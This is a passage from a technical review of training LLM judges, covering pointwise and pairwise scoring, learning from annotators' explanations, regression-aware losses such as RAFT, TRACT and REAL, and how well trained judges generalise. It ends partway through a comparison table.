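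In the table, the pointwise judge's lead over the pairwise one depends on how verdicts are scored. It is 10 points ahead if only consistent, correct verdicts count, but the two are equal with half credit. The pattern is the same for the 70-billion-parameter versions, where the pointwise judge leads by 65.0% to 61.2% on the strict measure and both get about 72% with half credit. Averaging the scores from several judgements of each response reduced ties further and raised accuracy at both sizes.

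### Right verdicts for bad reasons

All of these methods check only the verdict, and a judge can reach the right one through bad reasoning. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, give an example in which three models discuss two answers to the question of how long 20 shirts would take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both answers say 16 hours. One model calls it a tie because both answers are wrong, since the shirts all dry at the same time. Another calls it a tie on the grounds that both answers are equally good. A tie is the right verdict, so a check on the verdict alone would accept both judgements.

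Qian and colleagues trained a single model to write out whole discussions like this one. From 20,000 labelled pairs, they kept about 8,500 discussions in which the panel's verdict matched the human label. They then used RL with extra rewards based on how the discussion went. For example, the model loses reward if the discussion turns a correct majority into a wrong final verdict. These rewards check the reasoning at more points, but mostly by comparing intermediate verdicts with the same label.

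Checking a judge's reasons directly requires human reasons to compare them with. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response as the human expert, but its reasons were that the response had a heading about the character limit and used emoji. It did not count the characters or notice that the other response left out the product's name. To discourage this, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge with a reward that multiplies the score for the verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons match the human ones. A correct verdict with none of the human reasons therefore earns nothing. Their judge beat one trained on verdicts alone by three points on RM-Bench and seven on JudgeBench.

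### Learning from people's reasons

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) use human reasons without scoring the judge's rationale. They argue that rewarding the verdict gives the judge little guidance on which criteria to apply, because every token in the judgement gets the same credit. In mathematics, the main criterion is obviously correctness, but with a story or a piece of advice, the choice of criteria can decide the verdict.

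Their data come from HelpSteer3, where annotators explained each preference in a sentence or two. One model plays two roles. As the student, it writes a judgement of two responses. As the teacher, it gets the same prompt plus the annotator's explanation *z*, and calculates what it would have written next at each point in the student's text. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

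$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the prompt and everything the student has written before token *t*, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The preference label does not appear in the loss, but the explanation usually makes clear which response won. The judge gets no explanation when it is in use.

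The explanation affects some tokens much more than others. Hong and colleagues found that the passages that name and define criteria make up 16.7% of the text but 44.4% of the loss. The explanation can make the teacher either more or less certain than the student. After an annotator wrote that a response "correctly includes" something, the teacher gave a probability of 0.97 to "Correctness" as the next criterion. In a judgement of a story, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts, so the teacher spread its probability over words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

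Hong and colleagues suspect that copying the very certain predictions leads the student to memorise particular words. They measure the change in certainty with entropy *H*, which is higher when probability is spread over more options:

$$\Delta H_t = H\big(p(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big)$$

They drop the 70% of tokens with the highest values in each judgement and train on the rest. The table gives the results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, with RL on the verdict alone for comparison:

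| Test | RL on the verdict | Teacher, all tokens | Teacher, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| RewardBench 2, factual accuracy | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The explanations helped most where the choice of criteria matters, while RL on the verdict remained better at mathematics on RewardBench 2. Without token selection, the gains and losses cancelled out. The selection rule seems to matter, because dropping a random 70% of tokens averaged 79.6%, and dropping the 70% with the lowest values averaged 79.2%. In a separate test, each judge picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing. The pieces picked by the judge trained on selected tokens beat a set of reference responses 63.2%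 of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge trained by RL.

These results cover only verdicts on pairs, so they do not show that the rationales became sounder. The teacher and student are also the same model. If that model wrongly judges a program to be correct, and the annotator mentions only that the response was clearer, the teacher will probably repeat the mistake.

The quality of the explanations matters more than their length. Hong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 write a detailed rubric for each example, on average nearly eight times as long as the annotator's explanation. With the same selection of tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the rubrics had an average accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 79.0% when trained on the human explanations. The researchers suggest that the rubrics included criteria that had little to do with why people preferred one response over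 another.

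## How can training treat the score as a number?

When a response deserves a 5, a judge that gives it a 4 makes a smaller mistake than one that gives it a 1. Ordinary fine-tuning takes no account of this, because the cross-entropy loss on the score depends only on the probability of the right one. Suppose the right score is 1, and two judges both give it a probability of 0.6. Judge A puts the other 0.4 on a score of 2, and judge B puts it on 5:

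| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Expected score | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 |
| Squared error of the expected score | 0.16 | 2.56 |

The *expected score* is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Judge B's squared error is 16 times judge A's, but both judges have the same loss, so training does no more to correct judge B than judge A.

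### Reading the score from the probabilities

In ordinary decoding, the judge writes a single score, which is either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The *expected-score predictor* uses all the probabilities instead:

$$\hat{y}(x,c)=\sum_{k} k\;p(k\mid x,c)$$

Here *x* is the evaluation prompt, *c* is the rationale the judge has just written, and *k* runs over the possible scores. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to a score of 3 and 0.3 to a score of 4, its expected score is 3.3. If it assigns the 0.3 to a score of 2 instead, its expected score is 2.7. The most likely score is 3 in both cases, so the expected score can separate responses that would tie on the most likely score.

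The most likely score is the best guess if all wrong scores are equally bad, but the mean is better if the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size. Suppose 51% of raters would give a response a 1 and 49% would give it a 5. A judge that has learned these proportions perfectly and writes its most likely score will write 1, although the average rating is 2.96.

Expected scores can help even without special training. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's expected score with its most likely score in 120 combinations of model, prompt and test, and the expected score was more accurate in 92. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses from 1 to 9 without a rationale, its most likely scores tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs. Its expected scores were higher for the right response in 69% of those ties.

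Using the expected score helps less if the judge writes a rationale first. For the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2, switching to the expected score raised accuracy from 66.0% to 75.2% without a rationale, but only from 64.3% to 64.6% with one. Wang and colleagues argue that the rationale commits the judge to one line of reasoning, after which the judge assigns almost all the probability to a single score.

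A program also has to read the probabilities at the right position. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined the prompts of G-Eval, a method for grading summaries with a prompted model. In 44,800 judgements by seven models, the most likely token at the position where G-Eval reads the score was never one of the permitted scores. The expected score was therefore calculated from less likely tokens. Trained judges such as *LMUnit* (2024), which also outputs an expected score, can avoid this if every training example puts the score in the same place.

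### Training on the squared error

Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, put the expected score into the loss itself. Their method, RAFT, penalises the squared distance between the expected score and the reference score *y*\*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAFT}}=\big(\hat{y}(x)-y^*\big)^2$$

To see how this changes training, let *z*ₖ be the raw value that the model converts into the probability *p*ₖ of score *k*. The slope of the loss with respect to *z*ₖ determines how strongly training changes that value:

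$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{RAFT}}}{\partial z_k}=2\,(\hat{y}-y^*)\,p_k\,(k-\hat{y})$$

The slope is 0.19 for judge A's wrong score of 2 and 3.07 for judge B's wrong score of 5. Under cross-entropy, both slopes are 0.4.

Using expected scores with a model trained on cross-entropy does not fully solve the problem, because a small error in the probabilities matters more if it falls on a distant score. Lukasik and colleagues prove that on a scale from 0 to *N*, a model whose probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε (measured by KL divergence) can still have a squared error of at least

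$$\left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^2\varepsilon$$

For ε = 0.01, that is an error of at least 0.125 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and at least 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. So the potential damage is fairly small on the short scales most judges use.

Lukasik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models to predict a product's star rating from the text of a review. On music reviews, the two-billion-parameter model had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1.16 stars with cross-entropy and ordinary decoding. Using the expected score cut this to 0.88, and RAFT cut it to 0.50. The gain was much smaller on a test of predicting how similar two sentences are, where the error fell from 0.59 to 0.54.

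They also tried training the model to output a bare number, much as a conventional reward model does, again with squared error. On music reviews, its error was 0.52, almost as low as RAFT's, so most of the improvement seems to come from the loss. RAFT's small advantage probably comes from what the model learned about digits in pretraining. On reviews of wireless products, RAFT's error was 0.47 and the bare-number model's was 0.51, but when both started from random weights, RAFT's error was 1.85 and the bare-number model's was 0.94.

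The squared error depends only on the model's expected score. If the right score is 3, a model that gives 1 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of zero, although it would never write a 3. A judge trained on this loss alone may therefore write poor scores even when its expected scores are good.

### Training on the judge's own rationales

RAFT's models give a score with no explanation. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, extended the method to judges that write a rationale first. They add the squared error to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which covers both the rationale and the score:

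$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRACT}}=\lambda\big(\hat{y}(x,c)-y^*\big)^2-\log p_\theta(c,\,y^*\mid x)$$

The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments. Every rationale in the training data ends with "So the overall score is", which marks where a program should read the probabilities.

Chiang and colleagues train Mistral 7B in two stages. In the first, the model learns from the Feedback Collection, for which GPT-4 wrote the rationales and scores. The resulting model then writes a new rationale and score for every training prompt. Chiang and colleagues keep the new rationale but replace the score with GPT-4's. In the second stage, they train the original Mistral 7B on these new examples with the same loss.

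The second stage deals with a mismatch between training and use. A judge trained on GPT-4's rationales learns to predict the score that follows GPT-4's reasoning, but in use it has to score a response after its own. Chiang and colleagues measured the RMSE on the training examples with each kind of rationale:

| Model | Given the rationales it trained on | Given its own new rationales |
|---|---|---|
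| After the first stage | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| After the second stage | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Chiang and colleagues take the first row as a sign that the model has memorised GPT-4's rationales. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 was given the intended score before it wrote them. The tone of a rationale written to justify a 2 will usually suggest a low score, so the model can learn to infer the score from the tone without learning to judge the response. The first-stage model isn't given the right score when it writes its own rationales, so their tone reveals less about it. The second-stage model has to learn how much to rely on these rationales, which may be why its error is higher on the rationales it was trained on but lower on those it writes itself.

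Unlike the rejection sampling in the previous section, TRACT keeps every rationale, even one that argues for the wrong score. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 200 self-written rationales and 200 written by GPT-4, each with the original score attached. The self-written rationales averaged 4.50 out of 5, and GPT-4's averaged 4.78. Attaching a 4 to a rationale that argues for a 2 teaches the judge that such rationales are sometimes wrong, but it does not improve the reasoning.

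The table gives the average Pearson correlation with the reference ratings on Feedback Bench, FLASK, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, with one rationale per response:

| Rationales in training | Loss | How the score is read | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Written score | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's (first stage only) | Combined | Expected score | 0.556 |
| Self-written | Cross-entropy | Written score | 0.521 |
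| Self-written | Cross-entropy | Expected score | 0.617 |
| Self-written (full TRACT) | Combined | Expected score | 0.650 |

With GPT-4's rationales, using the combined loss and the expected score together made no difference. If the rationale already reveals the score, the model almost always predicts it correctly in training, so the squared error has little to correct.

With self-written rationales, using the expected score raised the correlation by 0.096, and changing the loss added another 0.033. Chiang and colleagues draw the written score at random from the judge's probabilities. A judge that has learned to treat its rationales as unreliable probably spreads its probability over several scores, so a single draw is noisy. That would explain why self-written rationales made the written scores worse but the expected scores better.

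TRACT also did better than Prometheus 2, which averaged 0.591 after starting from the same model and using additional pairwise data. With Llama-3.1-8B, TRACT reached 0.675, against 0.574 for ordinary training with rationales. RAFT without rationales reached 0.623 with Mistral, so much of TRACT's lead over ordinary training comes from treating the score as a number.

The order of training matters too. When the second stage continued from the first-stage model instead of starting from the original Mistral, the correlation fell to 0.515. The largest drop was on Feedback Bench, from 0.931 to 0.674. Chiang and colleagues also tried ordinary training followed by training on the squared error alone. Because the squared error doesn't penalize incoherent text, the model then wrote broken rationales and often left out the phrase that marks where the score begins. One short rationale praised the response,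 inserted "[5]" and then gave a score of 2.

### Rewarding rationales that lead to the right number

TRACT never compares one rationale with another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use reinforcement learning to make the more useful ones more likely. The usual reward in RL is 1 for the exact score and 0 for anything else, which treats a near miss like a large error. J1's pointwise reward also ignores distance, since it only checks which of two responses scores higher. REAL's reward uses the judge's probabilities:

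$$r_\theta(x,c)=-\big(\hat{y}_\theta(x,c)-y^*\big)^2+\lambda\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x,c)$$

Suppose the right score is 5 and the judge writes two rationales. After the first, it gives 5 a probability of 0.99 and 4 a probability of 0.01, so the expected score is 4.99. After the second, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, so the expected score is 4.70. The most likely score is 5 both times, so a reward based on the written score would usually be the same for both rationales. With λ = 1, REAL's rewards are −0.01 and −0.45, so training favours the first rationale.

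In ordinary RL, the reward for a given output does not depend on the model's parameters θ. Here it does, because the model's own probabilities are part of the reward. Changing θ therefore affects both which rationales the judge writes and how much reward each one earns. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\theta(x,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c\mid x)+\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,c)\,\big]$$

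The first term makes rationales with high rewards more likely. The judge writes 16 rationales for each prompt, and Zhang and colleagues compare each rationale's reward with the average reward of the other 15. The second term, which has a weight of only 0.01, adjusts the probabilities of the scores directly, as TRACT does. Removing the second term lowered the average correlation only from 0.679 to 0.673, so most of the gain over TRACT comes from training the judge to favor rationales with higher rewards.

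The results below are Pearson correlations computed from expected scores. For Mistral 7B, both kinds of RL started from a TRACT model, which reached 0.632 in Zhang and colleagues' own run. For Qwen3-32B, RL started from a model trained by SFT with the combined loss.

| Test | Mistral: TRACT | Mistral: standard RL | Mistral: REAL | Qwen3-32B: untrained | Qwen3-32B: SFT | Qwen3-32B: REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
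| Feedback Bench | 0.939 | 0.937 | 0.932 | 0.634 | 0.854 | 0.911 |
| FLASK | 0.507 | 0.516 | 0.560 | 0.543 | 0.521 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.562 | 0.580 | 0.633 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.651 |
| MT Bench | 0.521 | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.425 | 0.611 | 0.689 |
| Average | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.679 | 0.527 | 0.626 | 0.710 |

With Mistral, all of REAL's gain comes from the three tests that differ from the training data. REAL is slightly behind on Feedback Bench, which resembles that data. The larger model, Qwen, gains on all four tests, but its rank correlations are less impressive. On FLASK, its Spearman correlation was highest before any training as a judge, at 0.604, compared with 0.529 after SFT and 0.586 after REAL.

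Only part of REAL's advantage over standard RL comes from treating the score as a number. When Zhang and colleagues used the squared error of the written score as the reward, Mistral reached only 0.634. It reached 0.663 with their reproduction of JEPO, an earlier method that rewards a rationale according to the probability it gives to the right answer, regardless of how far away the wrong answers are. Using the probabilities therefore seems to account for more of the gain than measuring the distance between scores does, although the two methods also differ in other details.

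Like the methods in the previous section, REAL does not check whether the rationale is true. In an example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success, the judge scores a response that gives seven tips on time management. The expected score is 4.99, but the rationale praises the response for covering delegation and time-blocking, neither of which the response mentions.

### Why squared error suits a correlation test

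A correlation describes a whole set of scores, so it cannot serve directly as the reward for a single judgement. Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared error is a suitable substitute. Let μ(*x*, *c*) be the average reference score for a given prompt and rationale. The expected squared error is lowest when the judge's score equals μ. For Pearson's correlation ρ, they show that

$$\rho(\hat{y},y^*)=\rho(\hat{y},\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_{y^*}}$$

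where σ is a standard deviation. The fraction is the same whatever predictor the judge uses, so the correlation is highest when the judge's scores correlate perfectly with μ. That is true of μ itself, and also of μ multiplied by any positive number or shifted by a constant. The score that minimises the squared error therefore also maximises the correlation.

The proof assumes that both the reference scores and μ vary, and that the rationale contains no information about the reference score beyond what is in the prompt. The second assumption makes sense when the judge writes the rationale itself, but not when GPT-4 writes it already knowing the score. This assumption also implies that an ideal judge would give a response the same expected score whatever rationale it wrote. The rationale can still help a real judge work out what the prompt implies.

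The result concerns the best possible predictor, but an imperfect judge can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. When Zhang and colleagues gave the second term of the gradient its full weight, RMSE improved from 0.968 to 0.935, but the correlation fell from 0.679 to 0.667.

Nor does the squared error correct consistent errors in the reference scores, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

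### Averaging over several rationales

A judge can also write several rationales for the same response and average the scores. If *s* is a written score drawn at random, its variance for a given prompt has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid x,c)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\hat{y}(x,c)\big)$$

A judge's written score varies partly because the score is still uncertain after the judge has written a rationale, and partly because the expected score differs from one rationale to another. Averaging written scores gradually reduces both kinds of variation. Using the expected score removes the first kind immediately, so only the second has to be reduced by averaging.

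Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary judges improved as they averaged more scores, while TRACT's accuracy hardly changed. TRACT with one rationale still outperformed the ordinarily trained Mistral judge with several, but its advantage over Prometheus 2 was clear only when both used few rationales. REAL's correlation rose from 0.679 with one rationale to 0.681 with four, and stayed there with ten. These judges take little compute to run because one rationale is enough, but most of their remaining errors recur across rationales, so averaging cannot remove them.

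### How well the tests represent current use

The test sets contain responses from 2023 models, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of current models. Kim and colleagues report that the responses in Vicuna Bench and MT Bench come from WizardLM-13B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-Chat-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and that those in FLASK come from a similar group that includes Alpaca-7B and Bard. The reference ratings come largely from GPT-4.

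Vicuna Bench and MT Bench are also small, with 320 responses each. Chiang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.555 for TRACT on MT Bench. Fisher's transformation gives this correlation a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.63. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each set has only 80 prompts, with four responses to each. REAL's gains are harder to attribute to chance than a gain on one small test, because they appear on several tests and with three different models.

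Zhang and colleagues also tested the Mistral judges on newer responses, from o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 750 judgements for each. REAL agreed with GPT-4.1 on 81 to 98 of the 750, compared with 56 to 85 for TRACT and at most 5 for the untrained model. Agreement was slightly lower when Gemini 2.5 was the reference judge. REAL therefore kept its advantage over TRACT on newer responses, but it agreed with the reference judge on at most 13% of the judgements.

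## What does the model learn from the examples?

Training on evaluation examples usually brings a judge's scores closer to the reference ratings, but the improvement can have four sources. The model may learn the output format, so that a program can always find the score. It may learn how often each score occurs. It may learn patterns that predict the training labels, such as whatever GPT-4 does when told to write a mediocre answer. Or it may get better at assessing responses in general, including on criteria and kinds of response that the examples didn't cover. All four improve results on a test set built in the same way as the training data, so such a test can't show whether the judge will work on anything else.

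### Format, spread and familiar patterns

Every example ends in the same way, so a model can learn the format quickly, and part of a judge's measured improvement is simply that a program can now read its scores. Chiang and colleagues provide a comparison that mostly avoids this. They calculated expected scores from the probabilities of an untrained Llama-3.1-8B, which therefore never had to write a valid score. They did the same after training the model on the Feedback Collection with squared error. Neither version wrote a rationale. The table gives the correlations with the reference ratings:

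| Test | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.229 |
| FLASK | 0.445 | 0.493 | 0.048 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.487 | 0.541 | 0.054 |
| MT Bench | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.031 |

Training helped on all four tests, but the gain on Feedback Bench was five times the average gain on the other three. GPT-4 produced Feedback Bench in the same way as the training data, so most of what the model learned seems to be specific to that kind of data. The comparison may exaggerate this a little, because correlations are harder to raise on tests where most responses are similar in quality.

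With Mistral 7B, the same training raised the average correlation from 0.247 to 0.623, and results on the three outside tests rose by between 0.17 and 0.31. Before this training, Mistral may have given little probability to any score at the position where the program reads the score. If so, part of its larger gain comes from learning the format.

Correlations ignore the average score, so they don't show whether a judge has learned an unsuitable spread of scores. Prometheus's feedback hints that it has. When Kim and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare feedback from Prometheus and GPT-4, the workers preferred Prometheus's 58.6% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly for being vague and Prometheus's mostly for being too critical. Kim and colleagues think that training a model only to evaluate makes it look for faults. The balanced scores in the Feedback Collection may also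 contribute, because 60% of its responses have a score of 3 or lower, while many real chatbot answers in FLASK earned a 5. A judge that has learned the training spread will therefore tend to score real answers too low.

### Four judges outside their own tests

A judge that can assess responses in general should still work when the format, the criteria or the style of the responses changes. Huang, Qu and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) with four judges from 2023: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. They ran each judge on the others' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. In the table, the first three tests use pairs of responses, and their figures are the share of verdicts that match the labels. Prometheus's test uses single responses, and its figures are correlations with the reference scores.

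| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B, comparing directly | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | n/a |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each response | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

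Prometheus failed on pairs largely because of the format. It did very badly when prompted to choose between two responses, but its accuracy rose by 16 to 32 points when it scored each response separately and a program compared the scores. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained on pairs, had the opposite problem. Their scores for single responses correlated with the reference scores at only about 0.4, compared with 0.636 for GPT-3.5. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, did better when the format changed.

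The judges carried over quite well to other tests in the same format. JudgeLM was almost as accurate as PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J was more accurate than either. But all four judges had trained on single exchanges, and they did poorly on longer conversations. On MT-Bench's multi-turn conversations, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, which tests whether a judge prefers substance to style. Each test item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. In four of LLMBar's five sets, the incorrect answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is more fluent or detailed.

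| LLMBar set | JudgeLM 7B | PandaLM 7B | Auto-J 13B | Prometheus 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor | 23.1% | 16.5% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst | 26.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut | 46.8% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 76.6% |
| Manual | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 75.0% |

Every trained judge did worse than guessing on all four adversarial sets. A judge that only failed to detect the errors would get about half the pairs right, so these judges must have favoured the better-looking answer. Huang and colleagues do not report how the judges' base models did on LLMBar, so we can't tell from the table how much of this bias came from the training. The base models and the training are both plausible sources. In the experiment on teachers described earlier, an untrained Mistral model already did worse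 than guessing on misleading pairs, and training on GPT-4's judgements lowered its accuracy further.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the judges respond to criteria by asking Auto-J and Prometheus to check for one thing at a time, such as factual errors or toxic language, and then repeating the test with the judges' usual prompts. Changing the prompt mostly made little difference. When spotting false answers to questions, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time with the specific prompt and 59.6% with the usual one. Prometheus was right 47.9% and 48.9% of the time, and GPT-4 72.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges have lost the ability to follow such instructions, but one of their results contradicts this. When Auto-J had to choose the safer of two responses, the specific prompt raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Prometheus also depends on its rubrics to some extent, since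 it did worse on new criteria when Kim and colleagues left the rubrics out of its training.

When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both still gave the verdict first. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. It also cut GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the problem is not confined to models trained as judges.

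### Is a trained judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues infer that training on a single task turns a language model into a *task-specific classifier*, which maps one kind of input to a fixed set of labels and can do little else. To support this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first is Vicuna 7B, a chat model, which writes its judgement as text. The second is also Vicuna 7B, but with a new output layer that predicts the label or score directly, so it cannot write a rationale. The third is DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of Vicuna's size.

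| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

The models that cannot generate text did about as well as the generative model. DeBERTa fell behind only on Auto-J's test, where many of the inputs may be too long for it.

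The three models also gave very similar scores. On Prometheus's test, their correlations with one another were between 0.954 and 0.977, while their correlations with GPT-4's scores were about 0.63. Some agreement is inevitable, because all three learned the same labels *y*. If two models agreed for no other reason, the correlation between their scores would be

$$\rho_{12}=\rho_{1y}\,\rho_{2y}$$

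For the two versions of Vicuna, the formula gives 0.826 × 0.846, or 0.70, but the actual correlation is 0.96, so the two models also share many of their errors. For GPT-4 and the Vicuna that writes, the formula gives 0.61 and the actual correlation is 0.63, so their errors are almost unrelated. The trained models seem to have learned the same patterns from the data, and the ability to write made little difference to which ones.

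These results show that a model can do well on the judges' own tests without any general ability to assess. They do not show that training destroyed an ability the model had before, because that would require testing the base models on the changed formats and criteria. Huang and colleagues compare the judges mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were much stronger to begin with. Kim and colleagues did test the base model for Prometheus, Llama-2-Chat 13B, and training improved its results on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs that tests for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model scored the preferred response higher 73.8% of the time before training and 79.2% after. The training data contained no pairs, so some of what Prometheus learned carried over to a new task.

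A narrow judge can still be useful if its user knows when not to trust it. Huang and colleagues measured how spread out each judge's token probabilities were, subtracted the same figure for its base model, and had GPT-4 judge the least certain half of the cases instead. This raised JudgeLM's average accuracy on four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%. GPT-4 alone got 78.9% at about twice the cost.

### Broader data and newer models

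Huang and colleagues attribute the narrowness to training with one task and one fixed prompt, so broader data should help. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training two judges from the same Llama-2-Chat 13B model, one on the 1,000 rubrics of the Feedback Collection and the other on data from FLASK, which has only 12 broad criteria.

| Test | Untrained | 12 criteria | 1,000 rubrics |
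|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.517 | 0.467 |
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.454 | 0.860 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.307 | 0.466 |
| HHH Alignment | 73.8% | 67.4% | 79.2% |
| Human preferences on MT-Bench | 52.3% | 46.9% | 57.7% |

The judge trained on 12 criteria did best on FLASK, the source of its training data, but it became worse than the untrained model at predicting human preferences. The judge trained on 1,000 rubrics improved on every test. Its dataset was also about three times as large, so the wider range of rubrics may not explain all of the improvement.

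The FARE judges of 2025 were trained on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of task. Xu and colleagues found that the judges' verdicts on pairs depended less on the order of the responses as training went on. Averaged over several tests, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for the smaller judge and from 77.8% to 82.9% for the larger one. Most of the training data concerns mathematics, code and other reasoning, but FARE-8B also did well at rating single chat responses. It scored 0.611 on FLASK, compared with 0.350 for Auto-J, 0.470 for Prometheus 2 and 0.690 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues do not give the base model's result, so the training may not be the main reason for this score.

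Newer base models also show less preference for style. On RM-Bench, which also tests for this preference, FARE-20B's base model scored 89.9% before any training as a judge. The below-chance results on LLMBar are therefore a poor guide to judges built on recent models. But Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, still list biases towards length and format among the main weaknesses of existing judges, along with contradictions between a judge's scores and its pairwise verdicts. They train their judge to reduce both, and report less bias and better agreement with the reference labels.

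A judge trained on one format still has difficulty switching to another. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests models that had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about one image at a time, such as whether it was safe. When they had to choose between two images on the same criteria, the judge trained by SFT struggled, while one trained by RL did better. Huang and colleagues found much the same failure, and the difference between the two judges suggests that the training method matters as well as the data.

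Judges can also become outdated as the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers and paired a right response with a wrong one from the same model. They split the models into a weaker group and a stronger, generally newer group. On the mathematics questions, the weaker models were right 17 to 26% of the time and the stronger ones 42 to 50%. They then trained judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters on each group's responses, using SFT, DPO or both.

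On mathematics, every judge trained on the weaker models' responses was less accurate on the stronger models' responses. Judges trained on the stronger models' responses, with one exception, did worse on the weaker models' responses. Accuracy therefore depends partly on how closely the responses resemble those in training, though strong models' errors might also be harder to spot. Retraining on the stronger models' responses improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points with DPO, but only slightly with SFT.

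Nearly all the judges also did better on new responses to questions from their training data than on responses to new questions. They had probably learned the right answers to the training questions, so results on those questions would overstate how well they assess responses. The gap was largest for the biggest model.

### Does writing the rationale improve the score?

Classifiers without rationales did very well on the judges' own tests, so it is unclear whether judges need rationales. Several groups have trained judges both ways, and their results conflict. Each cell in the table gives the correlation with the reference ratings, first without rationales and then with them. All of these judges were trained on the Feedback Collection, and the last column also includes FLASK.

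| Judge and loss | Feedback Bench | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B, cross-entropy | 0.668 → 0.860 | 0.413 → 0.457 | n/a | n/a |
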